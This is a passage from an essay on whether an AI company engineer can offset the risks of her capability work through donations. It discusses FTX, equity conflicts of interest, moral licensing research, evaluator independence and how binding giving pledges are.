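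A bad reputation can spread to a person's associates. The effective altruism movement became associated with earning to give in finance, and 80,000 Hours thinks this put some people off joining. AI safety groups have more to lose, because they are supposed to criticise the industry that pays these donors. A politician might well discount a group's warning about AI companies if the group depends on donations from those companies' staff.

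Her colleagues may also change her views. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that workers at frontier companies can change their minds simply because of the people around them. The organization doubts that anyone's views would reverse completely, since the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. But a smaller change might be harder to notice, because she could keep worrying about AI while worrying a little less each year.

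She may also make the job respectable for people who will not donate. 80,000 Hours thinks this matters most when someone does something unusual and has a large audience. For finance, it guessed that the effect was good overall, because many people become bankers but very few bankers give away a large part of their income, so the donor mainly encourages others to give. The engineer may instead make the job more acceptable, because among friends who fear AI, donating is normal but joining a training team is unusual.

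If there is a one in five chance that her example leads a friend to take a similar job and give nothing, then in the middle case she must give $8,400 more a year to break even. If she published a popular defence of her choice and it led three readers to take similar jobs without donating, she would have to give $126,000 more a year.

In the forum discussion *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an academic who works on AI safety described a similar effect. The academic had written a report with several other academics and OpenAI's policy staff, and now thinks this probably made the company seem more trustworthy. An employee who is well known for her safety donations could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

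### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to earn to give, is now the main warning against it. According to Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill advised the young Bankman-Fried that he could do more good by taking a well-paid job in finance and donating than by working for a charity. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* that it had also encouraged him and held him up as an example.

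When FTX collapsed, Hoffower (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* that Bankman-Fried had pledged to give away most of a $26 billion fortune but used customers' money to cover his company's losses. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that FTX's leaders had probably used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, although FTX's terms of service prohibited this. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction, and he applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

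The collapse changed the advice people like the engineer receive. 80,000 Hours (2023) said it had become more sceptical of trying to get extremely rich in order to give, though it did not rule this out. It expanded its case against harmful careers, put more emphasis on character and accountability, and toned down its language about doing the most good. It thought Bankman-Fried's unusual willingness to maximise a single goal had plausibly contributed to the disaster.

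The clearest lesson of FTX is that a plan to donate does not excuse fraud. 80,000 Hours now lists fraud among the things nobody should do while earning to give. FTX also shows how badly people can misjudge a gamble they believe is for the greater good. The engineer is gambling too, and most of the people who would suffer if she were wrong will never know that she weighed the risk.

Charities also learned what depending on one donor is like. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours removed founding new projects from its list of priority careers, partly because funding had changed. The money may also have lowered standards while it lasted. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls that almost anyone who used the right vocabulary could get a project funded in the FTX years, and senses standards falling again now that people expect large sums from Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's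 share price could leave charities with the same gap in their budgets, even without a crime like the one that wiped out Bankman-Fried's money.

The FTX case is much less informative about lawful work. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), an essay by a journalist who had expected him to give billions to very good causes, concluded that earning to give was not the problem. One forum commenter made a similar point: anyone who thinks advice to earn to give is bad in itself must explain either why it is wrong to recommend a well-paid job, or why it becomes wrong when the worker also gives to charity. The engineer could answer this for her own job, since she thinks the work is harmful, but nothing about FTX shows that it is. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger of corruption is small in ordinary salaried jobs and much greater where someone might make a fortune. An engineer with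 shares in an AI company is somewhere between the two.

Oliver Habryka said in the 2023 thread that earning to give through capability work was worse than Bankman-Fried's theft, but he qualified the remark when another participant objected. He accepted that the average capability researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried, because each one adds so little to the risk. He also thought that clear lines are easier to draw about fraud, so most people should react to the two differently. But he judged that founding a company like OpenAI was substantially worse than what Bankman-Fried did. Another participant in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* warned that if people in the movement stop judging each other's jobs, they will end up trusting companies like FTX. That is a good reason for the engineer to welcome criticism from her friends, even though her job is legal.

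### Legality as a rule

In *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, Jeff Kaufman proposed a simpler test, which is to avoid any work that is illegal or would be illegal if people understood what it involved. He thinks the harm of most jobs is too hard to estimate. To judge a job in the oil industry, for example, a worker would have to know how much oil the company would produce without her, whether cheap oil replaces dirtier coal, and how far cheap energy helps people out of poverty. Lawmakers have already tried to forbid profitable activities that do too much harm to others. They wrote these laws with workers who keep their pay in mind, so the rule does not depend on how favorably a donor views her own case.

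The engineer's work is legal, so she passes the first half of the test. Kaufman includes the second half because laws can be slow to catch up, and AI is one of his examples. He expects that if most people understood the costs and benefits of creating very powerful AI systems, they would prohibit it. By his rule, she should refuse the job no matter how much she would donate.

Kaufman calls the rule only a rough guide and gives exceptions. One covers cases where no law could stop the harmful versions of an activity without also stopping closely related work that does good. AI companies could argue that this exception applies to them. The larger problem is that the second half of the rule depends on a guess about what an informed public would want. People who fear AI and people who don't will both tend to guess that the public would agree with them, so the rule adds little to what they already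 believed.

A reader replied that 80,000 Hours seems stricter than Kaufman. This is probably true for most jobs, since plenty of lawful work does serious harm, but Kaufman may be stricter about AI. 80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards the most powerful systems. It makes exceptions, for example for someone who has great trust in the company, while Kaufman's rule has no exception for trusted companies.

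### Tobacco, weapons or ordinary industry

80,000 Hours has also listed jobs that are probably too harmful even for someone who donates. They include marketing cigarettes or gambling, factory farming, developing weapons, and making financial firms highly risky. It warns that it did not research the list thoroughly. The list does not include work at AI companies, which 80,000 Hours discusses in a separate article on frontier companies.

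Of these jobs, the one that makes a financial firm riskier is perhaps most like the AI engineer's. Both slightly raise the chance of a disaster that would hurt people who never dealt with the company. Tobacco differs because its harm is certain and well measured, at about 8 million deaths a year, and comes from using the product as intended. Weapons are made to kill, though their makers can say that the weapons deter attacks. Most of what AI does is as harmless as what other software does, but an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than tobacco does.

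Some critics think the size of the possible catastrophe is enough reason to refuse a job that advances AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that nobody can know how close the leading companies are to a catastrophe, so all their work on more powerful models is irresponsible. Other people weigh each job separately. In *Is it ethical to work in AI content evaluation*, someone paid to assess AI models' answers considered giving part of the pay to AI safety groups. The worker would rather quit if the work was harmful enough, and was also considering doing only the tasks that seemed safe, for less money.

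An Anthropic employee who does capability work argued in an online discussion that taking an AI job shows less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if its effects could be much worse. The employee said that most people at AI companies don't believe they are doing such harm. The employee thought that capability work at Anthropic reduced the risk overall, but put the chance that this was a horrible mistake at about 25%. A critic called the comparison special pleading. The critic replied that tobacco work seems worse only because people have condemned it for decades, and that AI staff have already heard the warnings, some from their own chief executives.

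The employee then conceded that for someone who shared all the critic's beliefs, taking a typical AI job would be a worse moral failing than taking a job in tobacco. The engineer shares enough of those beliefs to think her work is dangerous, so she can't use ignorance as an excuse.

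## How pay and shares affect judgement

The engineer has to judge all of this herself, and she will be richer if she decides in favour of the job. On the earlier figures, taking it and giving away $42,000 leaves her $258,000 a year better off before tax. This can bias her judgement even if she doesn't lie to herself, because the $42,000 came from multiplying four uncertain inputs. If the true value of each is one and a half times what she assumed, she should give about $213,000 (42,000 × 1.5⁴), yet each error is small enough to seem like an honest guess.

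An engineer who owns shares in the AI company she works for has a conflict of interest for as long as she holds them. Suppose she owns $1 million of shares and finds a fault in a new model that may or may not be dangerous. If reporting it would delay the release and lower the share price by 10%, she would lose $100,000. An engineer with no shares would lose nothing directly. In practice, few engineers could move the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but the people who approve new models can. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, points out that a company's leaders have the most influence over such decisions and also own the most shares.

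He distinguishes two ways shares can do damage. They may make a person slower to believe that a model is dangerous, or she may see the danger clearly but find that the best decision for a shareholder differs from the best one for the world. The second problem is easier to guard against because she knows she is choosing between the two.

### The exchange over Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced his move in November 2025, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The commenter thought that people who evaluate Claude should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith called the commenter Adam in his reply, so this was very probably Adam Scholl. In an exchange collected in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl had asked a similar question of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy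 who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights, and that nobody would think him impartial anyway while he was married to the company's president. That may be true of him, but an ordinary employee can't make the same argument, because giving up the shares could remove much of the employee's financial conflict.

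Carlsmith accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that refusing equity would solve much of the problem, though someone with only a cash salary may also keep quiet to protect it. But the equity was worth too much for him to turn down casually. He could donate some of the money, and he also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

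He was also unsure what rule he would promote by refusing the shares. A company could pay all its staff, or only its safety staff, in cash without changing anyone's total pay. But if safety staff gave up their shares and got nothing in return, safety jobs would pay far less than capability jobs, and able researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capability work. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep discussing them with colleagues and friends, and give them up later if his role or opinion changed. The weakness of this plan is that if the shares distort his judgement, that will also affect his decision about whether to keep them.

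Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, defended holding shares. In October 2024 Thomas was working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, so Thomas's position is closer to the engineer's than Carlsmith's is. Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half the equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. Thomas noticed no influence from the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. To Thomas, colleagues and surroundings seemed to distort people's views far more. Thomas guessed that a decision such as whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects those views at least ten times as much as owning equity does.

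Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Thomas agreed that this was a risk, but listed some more likely sources of bias, including a secure, high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Thomas still felt sure that the shares contributed only a tiny fraction of the bias, but accepted that readers might not believe this. Elsewhere, Thomas had suggested that Anthropic's leaders might report things in self-serving ways that don't feel like deception to them. Shares could presumably influence an employee in the same unnoticed way, so an employee's failure to notice any influence is weak evidence that there is none.

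The comparison with colleagues is more persuasive. If surroundings distort the engineer's judgement ten times as much as her shares do, giving away every share would remove only about a tenth of the problem. Another commenter thought this might well be true but, contrary to Thomas, concluded that staff should refuse equity and also plan how to resist the views of the people around them. This seems right, because a smaller bias is still worth removing if it is easier to remove, and the engineer can sell her shares more easily than she can replace her friends.

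Pay also affects who those colleagues are. In an August article on Anthropic's worry about money taking priority over its mission, Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on private coaching to win job offers. One coaching company's founder thought the expense made sense for someone whose salary would rise by $200,000. If high pay attracts people who care less about safety, those colleagues may influence the engineer's opinions even if she gives away all her own money.

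One reader wondered whether a man was right for the job in the first place if owning shares could sway his judgement. The answer was that people can barely measure the risk from AI, so it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision. Even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is that unclear, which is why society usually prefers powerful people not to have large conflicts of interest.

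One commenter also argued for keeping shares. An employee who asks for a delay that would reduce the value of her own equity may persuade colleagues who would lose money too. The commenter did not think this would work on the public, because many people already believe that companies talk about extinction to attract business. Thomas agreed that Carlsmith might have a stronger reason than most staff to be visibly free of a conflict of interest. The engineer's job involves little public judgement of safety, so she has less need to prove her independence to outsiders.

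### Shares and silence at OpenAI

A company can also use equity to discourage criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that his shares were worth at least 85% of his family's wealth.

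The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he expected to lose his shares, but the change of policy seems to have let him keep them, so it is not quite accurate to say that he gave them up in order to speak.

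Some former staff still worried that OpenAI could exclude them from its organised share sales, which were their main chance to turn shares in a private company into cash. Anthropic's staff will soon be able to sell on the stock market, so their employer will have less of this power over them. But the controversies about Anthropic listed in Carlsmith's post also include secret agreements not to criticise the company.

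Kokotajlo shows that someone can own a great deal of equity and still speak out. But his case is weak evidence of how often people do, because those who signed could not say so. It also shows a limit of pledging shares. If he had promised all of his to AI safety groups, signing would not have made him any richer, but refusing would have cost those groups the money. A generous person could easily have persuaded himself that staying silent was the altruistic choice.

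### Donating, wasting or refusing the money

Jay Bailey was considering a job on the safety team at a frontier AI company, and thought that most people who join such teams wrongly believe they can resist the incentives. To try to remove the influence of money, Bailey promised several close friends to donate any pay above what a less lucrative job would have offered. Bailey's instinctive interest in the job fell almost immediately, although no company had yet made an offer. Bailey had not noticed the attraction of the money before, and could detect it only by comparing the job with and without the extra pay.

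This is one person's account of a feeling, and Bailey was looking for the effect. But the experiment is easy to try, and the engineer could learn more from it than Bailey did. Bailey wanted the job for the safety work, so a promise to give away the money should have made little difference. The engineer says she wants the AI job because of what she could donate. If she commits all $300,000 of her surplus pay and still wants the job, that supports her account of her motives. If she loses interest, she was probably hoping to keep some of the money.

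A commitment like Bailey's would stop her from gaining personally, but she would still want the company to do well for the sake of the groups she funds. In the discussion about pledges for AI company staff, one participant argued that only a much stranger promise would make it easier to resist an employer. The participant proposed that staff "burn" nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 by giving it to a random, ineffective charity. This would remove the reason that donors who think their money does good have to keep earning it and to do what the company asks.

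The next table returns to the engineer's $1 million of shares and the fault that would reduce their price by 10%.

| What she does with the shares | Loss to her | Loss to causes she values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | $100,000 | $0 |
| Commits half to AI safety | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Commits all to AI safety | $0 | $100,000 |
| Commits all to a cause she does not value | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses them | $0 | $0 |

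Wasting the money protects her judgement better than donating it, but it defeats her reason for taking the job, because money given to a cause she thinks useless can't offset any harm. She could give $42,000 to AI safety and waste the other $258,000 of her surplus, but she would then waste about six times as much as she gave to the cause she believes in. That is hard to justify for someone with so little say over what the company releases.

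Even if the engineer wasted the money, she would not be indifferent to the share price. Thomas argued that personal equity adds very little to an employee's altruistic reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed, because so many colleagues plan to donate to similar causes, and guessed that 99% of that incentive would remain without the equity. If the forum guess is right that about $105 billion of Anthropic's value will go to AI safety, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the field $10.5 billion, or about 100,000 times the engineer's own $100,000. If she reasons like an altruist, this will influence her whatever she does with her shares. In practice she may care far more about her own gift, and she can remove that part of the incentive.

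Refusing equity is the easiest remedy for outsiders to understand. Thomas had seriously considered refusing it or irrevocably committing all of it to charity, mainly so that at least one employee would be visibly free of this bias in a crisis. Like wasting the money, refusing it would leave the engineer with less to donate. The company would also pay less for her work, which is odd if she thinks that work makes the world more dangerous.

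She would do better to ask for the same value in cash. If the company won't agree, she could sell her shares as soon as the rules allow, but she would lose any hedge they provided and still have an interest in the shares she had yet to earn. Scholl would ideally like people who influence risk assessments to sell their shares across the whole AI industry, but thinks shares in their own employer create a much worse conflict because these people can directly affect the company's value. Refusing shares therefore makes most sense for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. An engineer who makes training more efficient would give up a lot of donations by refusing them, and her independence would matter in fewer decisions.

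### Whether giving makes people less careful

Donating could also harm the engineer's judgement. In psychology, moral licensing is a tendency to allow oneself a bad act after a good one. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this might happen. A good act may earn moral credit that a person can use to offset a later wrong. Or it may serve as a credential that makes later behaviour look more innocent. The engineer might think that her donations make up for a dangerous shortcut at work, or that someone who gives so much to AI safety would not take one.

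The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller ran the best-known experiments in 2001. In one, participants said whether they agreed with either blatantly sexist statements about "most women" or milder ones about "some women". They then said whether a man or a woman would better suit a job selling cement to builders. Men who had rejected the blatant statements were more willing to prefer a man, apparently because they had already shown they were not sexist. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Women showed almost no effect.

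Later studies found much smaller effects. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined many experiments and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. An effect of that size means a randomly chosen person who has just done something good will behave worse than a randomly chosen person who has not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18. The other reduced it to −0.05, which would mean good acts make people behave very slightly better afterwards.

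New experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. A large multi-site project repeated the cement study and found an effect of only 0.14. Xiao and colleagues repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 Americans. Participants first chose among five job applicants, the best of whom was a white man, a white woman or a black man, depending on the group. They then said who would suit a second job. People whose best candidate was black were hardly more willing to prefer a white worker for it, with an effect between 0.02 and 0.08. People whose best candidate was a woman were less inclined to prefer a man, which is the opposite of the expected effect.

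Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published studies that could be run online, using samples two and a half times as large as the originals. The original studies had reported licensing in 73% of their findings. Of the 25 findings in the repeated studies, only two showed licensing. Five showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 18 showed no clear effect. One of the two that showed licensing is relevant to people who work for companies with a public mission. In it, people who had earned money through a socially minded online platform were less honest in reporting their income for tax.

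Whether participants are being watched may explain some of the disagreement. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 when participants knew that someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing depends on reputation. Once other people think well of someone, she can behave a little worse without losing their good opinion. This would explain why online replications, in which nobody watches the participants, find so little effect. But the figure for observed behaviour is uncertain, because it rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and the plausible range runs from zero to 0.79.

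If this explanation is correct, the engineer should worry more about being a well-known donor than about donating. Bailey told friends about the commitment so that they could ask whether Bailey was keeping it, but having an audience may be what makes licensing possible. Perhaps she should tell only a few people, chosen because they will question her rather than admire her.

The size of the gift may also matter. Donnelly and colleagues mention earlier research in which good acts that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led to more good behaviour, though they say nobody understands the pattern well. Some field evidence on offsets fits it. Grant Jacobsen, Matthew Kotchen and Michael Vandenbergh studied the electricity bills of households in Memphis, Tennessee, that paid extra for green power. Those that bought the smallest amount on offer then used 2.5% more electricity, while those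 that bought more did not change their use. The households chose how much to buy, so the larger buyers may have cared more about the environment. Still, a token gift seems more likely to make the engineer complacent than one she notices every month.

None of this research tested careers, and nobody has run a long-term randomised trial of donating among AI engineers. Most of the experiments lasted minutes and measured small or imaginary choices, such as whom to hire for an invented job. Licensing is also about what people do after a good act, whereas the engineer decides on the job and the donation together. The evidence gives her little reason to fear that donating will make her a worse person. The more plausible danger is that after the first few donations she will think she has dealt with the problem and stop checking whether the job is still worth the harm.

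### The charge of convenient reasoning

In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, written just after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) mocks the idea that the company's newly rich staff would follow their principles wherever they led. She writes that utilitarianism is attractive in practice because people can so easily persuade themselves that what benefits them also benefits everyone else. She thinks this is especially easy when the good comes from money. Her examples are the mansions and luxury vegan restaurants that people in effective altruism have defended as ways to attract rich donors. She jokes that the same reasoning would justify buying private jets if they converted a single billionaire.

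Stock also repeats a former Anthropic employee's account of being asked in a job interview whether he would commit two thirds of his equity to charity. The employee wasn't sure whether the offer depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares. If promising to give helps people get hired, a pledge is weaker evidence that someone cares about the cause.

Scharpf (2026), an economist who has spent two decades building social enterprises, argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that promising to give away billions does not excuse reckless greed today. Scharpf contrasts the founders' pledges with the more than 90 pages in Anthropic's listing documents that warn investors about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A participant in the discussion about staff pledges went further, describing economic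 reasoning in general as a way to subvert moral obligations.

A defender could answer that a convenient conclusion may still be true. The engineer's donation could remove more risk than her work adds even if she enjoys being rich. Utilitarians also aren't the only people who can reason in self-serving ways. Someone who believes in strict moral rules can describe the harm as a side effect, and someone who refuses the job may care more about feeling blameless than about the result. Stock's examples also depend on people spending the money on themselves. An engineer who gives away all her surplus pay can't easily be accused of accepting the argument so she can live in luxury, though she may still enjoy the status and the interesting work.

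This answers the claim that the argument must be false, but it doesn't make the engineer's own estimates trustworthy. Estimates of how much she needs to donate differ so widely that she could easily find the answer she wants. Stock's criticism applies most strongly to someone who picks one of the lowest figures and keeps the rest of the money. The engineer could let someone with no stake in her decision choose the inputs before she sees the result. She may have trouble finding such a person among her friends, since one who works at a safety group may be hoping for a donation from her. A forum commenter has similarly warned that people in effective altruism who expect Anthropic's staff to fund their causes may go easy on the company.

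## Choosing recipients and making the commitment binding

An employee who joins an AI company to make AI safer and then funds the same kind of safety work is betting twice on the same approach. The person who raised this objection in the discussion about staff pledges thought offsetting could still work if donors chose recipients that specifically hedge against the harm the donors do.

The engineer's colleagues will probably recommend research they already admire, so if she asks them where to give, she could easily end up backing her company's approach with her donations too.

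Suppose a donor works for an AI company whose methods for keeping AI safe have an even chance of working. Her job does no harm if the methods work and 10 units of harm if they fail. A gift to research that improves those methods does 16 units of good if they work and none if they fail. A gift to a group that campaigns for outside inspection does 2 units of good if they work and 11 if they fail.

| Plan | Methods work | Methods fail | Average |
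|---|---|---|---|
| Job alone | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Job and research gift | +16 | −10 | +3 |
| Job and inspection gift | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |

The research gift is better on average, so a donor who trusts her probabilities and cares only about the expected result should choose it. But she formed her 50% estimate among people who built the methods, so it may be too high. If the true chance is 35%, the plan with the research gift does harm on average (−0.9), while the plan with the inspection gift still does some good (+1.35).

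### What would count as a counterweight

To offset the harm the job might do, a donation has to fund work that would help if the employer's strategy is wrong. Such work might expose a dangerous model, make the company meet a legal standard or slow down the whole industry.

A lot of technical research does badly on this test. Improving the methods a company already uses helps most if those methods basically work, and the company might have paid for the improvement anyway. Research on containing a model that nobody trusts does better, because it matters most when training has failed to make the model safe. So does research that looks for flaws in current methods. But technical results protect nobody until a company acts on them, and a company with the wrong strategy may not.

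Governance work can lead to rules that a company has to obey, but some of it depends on companies' goodwill. METR tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic with their permission, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out they could refuse. Voluntary standards that suit the employer are therefore a weak counterweight. A law that let a regulator stop a release would be a much stronger one.

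Political giving depends a lot on the employer. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. About 70 people gave an average of $12,500 each. OpenAI staff had given more than $300,000. Anthropic staff gave the most to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass a similar law in California. Both laws aim to make AI development more transparent.

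Public First, an advocacy group that Anthropic funds, supported both candidates too. An Anthropic engineer who gave to Bores was therefore backing much the same political strategy as her employer, so her gift was hardly a hedge, though she may have been right to make it. The same gift from an OpenAI engineer was a clearer counterweight. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that OpenAI's president is a donor to Leading the Future, a group that spent millions against Bores.

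Staff can also pay for things their company's money cannot. Anthropic specified that its $20 million gift to Public First's advocacy arm could not go toward influencing federal elections. Individuals can give directly to candidates, who may spend the money on staff and rallies, whereas outside groups may not coordinate their spending with a campaign. An individual can give each candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. To give $42,000 this way, the engineer would need six candidates worth supporting.

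She could give larger sums to advocacy groups. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that donors should prefer them to research charities, because the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025 while the biggest AI safety advocacy group spent $310,000. The gap has probably narrowed since then, because Anthropic alone has given Public First's advocacy arm $40 million this year, according to Canelakes. But a group that gets so much money from one AI company is not an ideal counterweight to that company. Outsiders also can't always tell who is funding the group. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the group's election money came from donors who had not revealed their names.

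### Critics who depend on the industry's staff

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay from early 2026, argues that donations from Anthropic's staff could weaken the groups that are supposed to oversee the company. "Moloch" is Scott Alexander's name for a trap in which sensible individual choices produce a result nobody wanted. The essay defines a group as captured once its dependence on funders makes it less able to publish findings that threaten their interests, even if it has never had such findings. A drug company that funds the institute testing its drugs creates this problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest.

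Even if no donor makes a threat, an evaluator's director can work out how much funding a critical report might cost before deciding how to word it. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million, of which $4 million comes from Anthropic staff who each give a fixed number of shares. If it reports a serious fault in a new model and the share price falls by 10%, it loses $400,000 even if it offends nobody. If half of those donors also stop giving, it loses $2.2 million in total.

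The essay considers the objections that Anthropic employs thousands of people with different views, that drug company staff often donate to the industry's critics, and that governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have also begun to pay for work on AI safety. It therefore predicts that, if the worry is justified, over the next five years Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. If more than half the money comes from outside the industry, and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the worry was wrong.

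The 40% figure would be easy to reach. If other donors kept giving $1.85 billion a year, as they did this year, donations from Anthropic shares would have to total about $1.2 billion a year. That is little more than 1% of $105 billion, one forum post's guess at how much would eventually go to AI safety. It is much less certain that the groups would then hold back.

Anthropic recognises part of the problem in its safety policy. The version announced in February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might do the reviews, according to Transformer. Anthropic also matches its staff's gifts of equity, and Pollard reports that it pays the match in a class of its own shares. These shares carry no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form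 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but a reviewer that received them would have a financial interest in the company until it sold them.

Groups have different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. In March, Transformer found that Epoch AI accepted money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' staff. Transformer's own publisher refuses such gifts. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual staff if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's donation page, *Why donate?*, is stricter and rules out any gift made "by or at the direction of" frontier company employees, so the engineer could not give through a fund she advises either.

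The usual reply is that refusing the money leaves the work undone. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited hiring because METR competes with AI companies on pay. If each hire costs $500,000 a year, refusing $5 million means ten fewer people checking the most powerful models, and some of them may take jobs building those models instead.

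This reply is strong if nobody else will pay, but it is weaker in 2026, when several large funders who don't work at AI companies are looking for good projects. The engineer could even use funging by giving to a research group that doesn't judge her employer, so that another donor can give less to that group and more to METR. This might not happen unless she arranges it with the other donor.

Refusing AI companies' money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent of them. Companies give METR free access to their models, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that an evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism if it fears losing access.

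### Funding friends

AI safety is a small field, so a donor who works in AI will often know the people asking for money. In the comments on *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, a post by a member of Coefficient's AI policy team, a reader was nervous about people giving money to a community where they also work and socialise. The team member agreed that donors should apply "a pretty strong penalty" to such gifts, and suggested looking for promising work by people thousands of miles away.

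Another forum commenter thought that giving to people in one's own social circle could easily do more harm than good. The commenter gives to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and has no friends among the recipients. That avoids the conflict of interest but makes no use of what an insider knows about AI. The engineer could instead recommend a friend's project to a donor who doesn't know the friend, explain how she knows about it, and donate her own money elsewhere.

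### How hard each commitment is to reverse

The engineer takes the job now and donates later, so others have reason to ask what would happen if she changed her mind.

| Commitment | How she could back out | What she can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Private intention | Change her mind without telling anyone | Everything |
| Public pledge | Break her word and accept the embarrassment | Everything |
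| Legally binding pledge | Break a contract, or use any exception in it | Often the charity and the date |
| Donor-advised fund | She can't take the money back | Which charities receive it, and when |
| Immediate gift | She can't | Nothing |

Giving What We Can runs the best-known public pledge in effective altruism, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. The pledge has no legal force. Dario Amodei has signed it, as has Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic and co-wrote the paper on carbon offsetting. Anthropic's founders have also publicly pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

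Keeping voting rights is no longer a good reason for the founders to delay giving away shares, though Karnofsky gave it as one reason for his wife to keep some of hers. Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its listing, the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. Each founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

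A legally binding pledge, like the one Drake Thomas made for half of an Anthropic equity grant, protects charities if the donor changes their mind. Moving shares into a donor-advised fund protects them more, because the donor can't get the shares back. But the money could then sit in the fund for years while the danger it was meant to reduce gets worse. To prevent this, the engineer could write down a date for each payment and ask someone to check that it's made.

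An immediate gift is the hardest to reverse. It is also the best for the recipient's independence, because a group with three years' money in the bank can criticise the donor's employer more freely than one waiting for next year's cheque. But the donor can't redirect the money if the group's research turns out to speed up AI. She might do best to bind herself to an amount and a timetable, and choose the recipient only when each payment is due.

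Employees of a private company may not be able to give their shares away when they want to. OpenAI told its staff that they could donate shares after a sale to the investor SoftBank. But about 18 months passed before it opened the programme to current and former staff in November 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that staff then had only a short time to decide, although the company advised them to consult tax or financial advisers.

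In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold a total of $6.6 billion in shares. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each. The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* says that some sellers put their remaining shares in donor-advised funds. An engineer at a private company should probably promise part of her cash salary as well, so that her donations don't depend on when her employer lets her donate shares.

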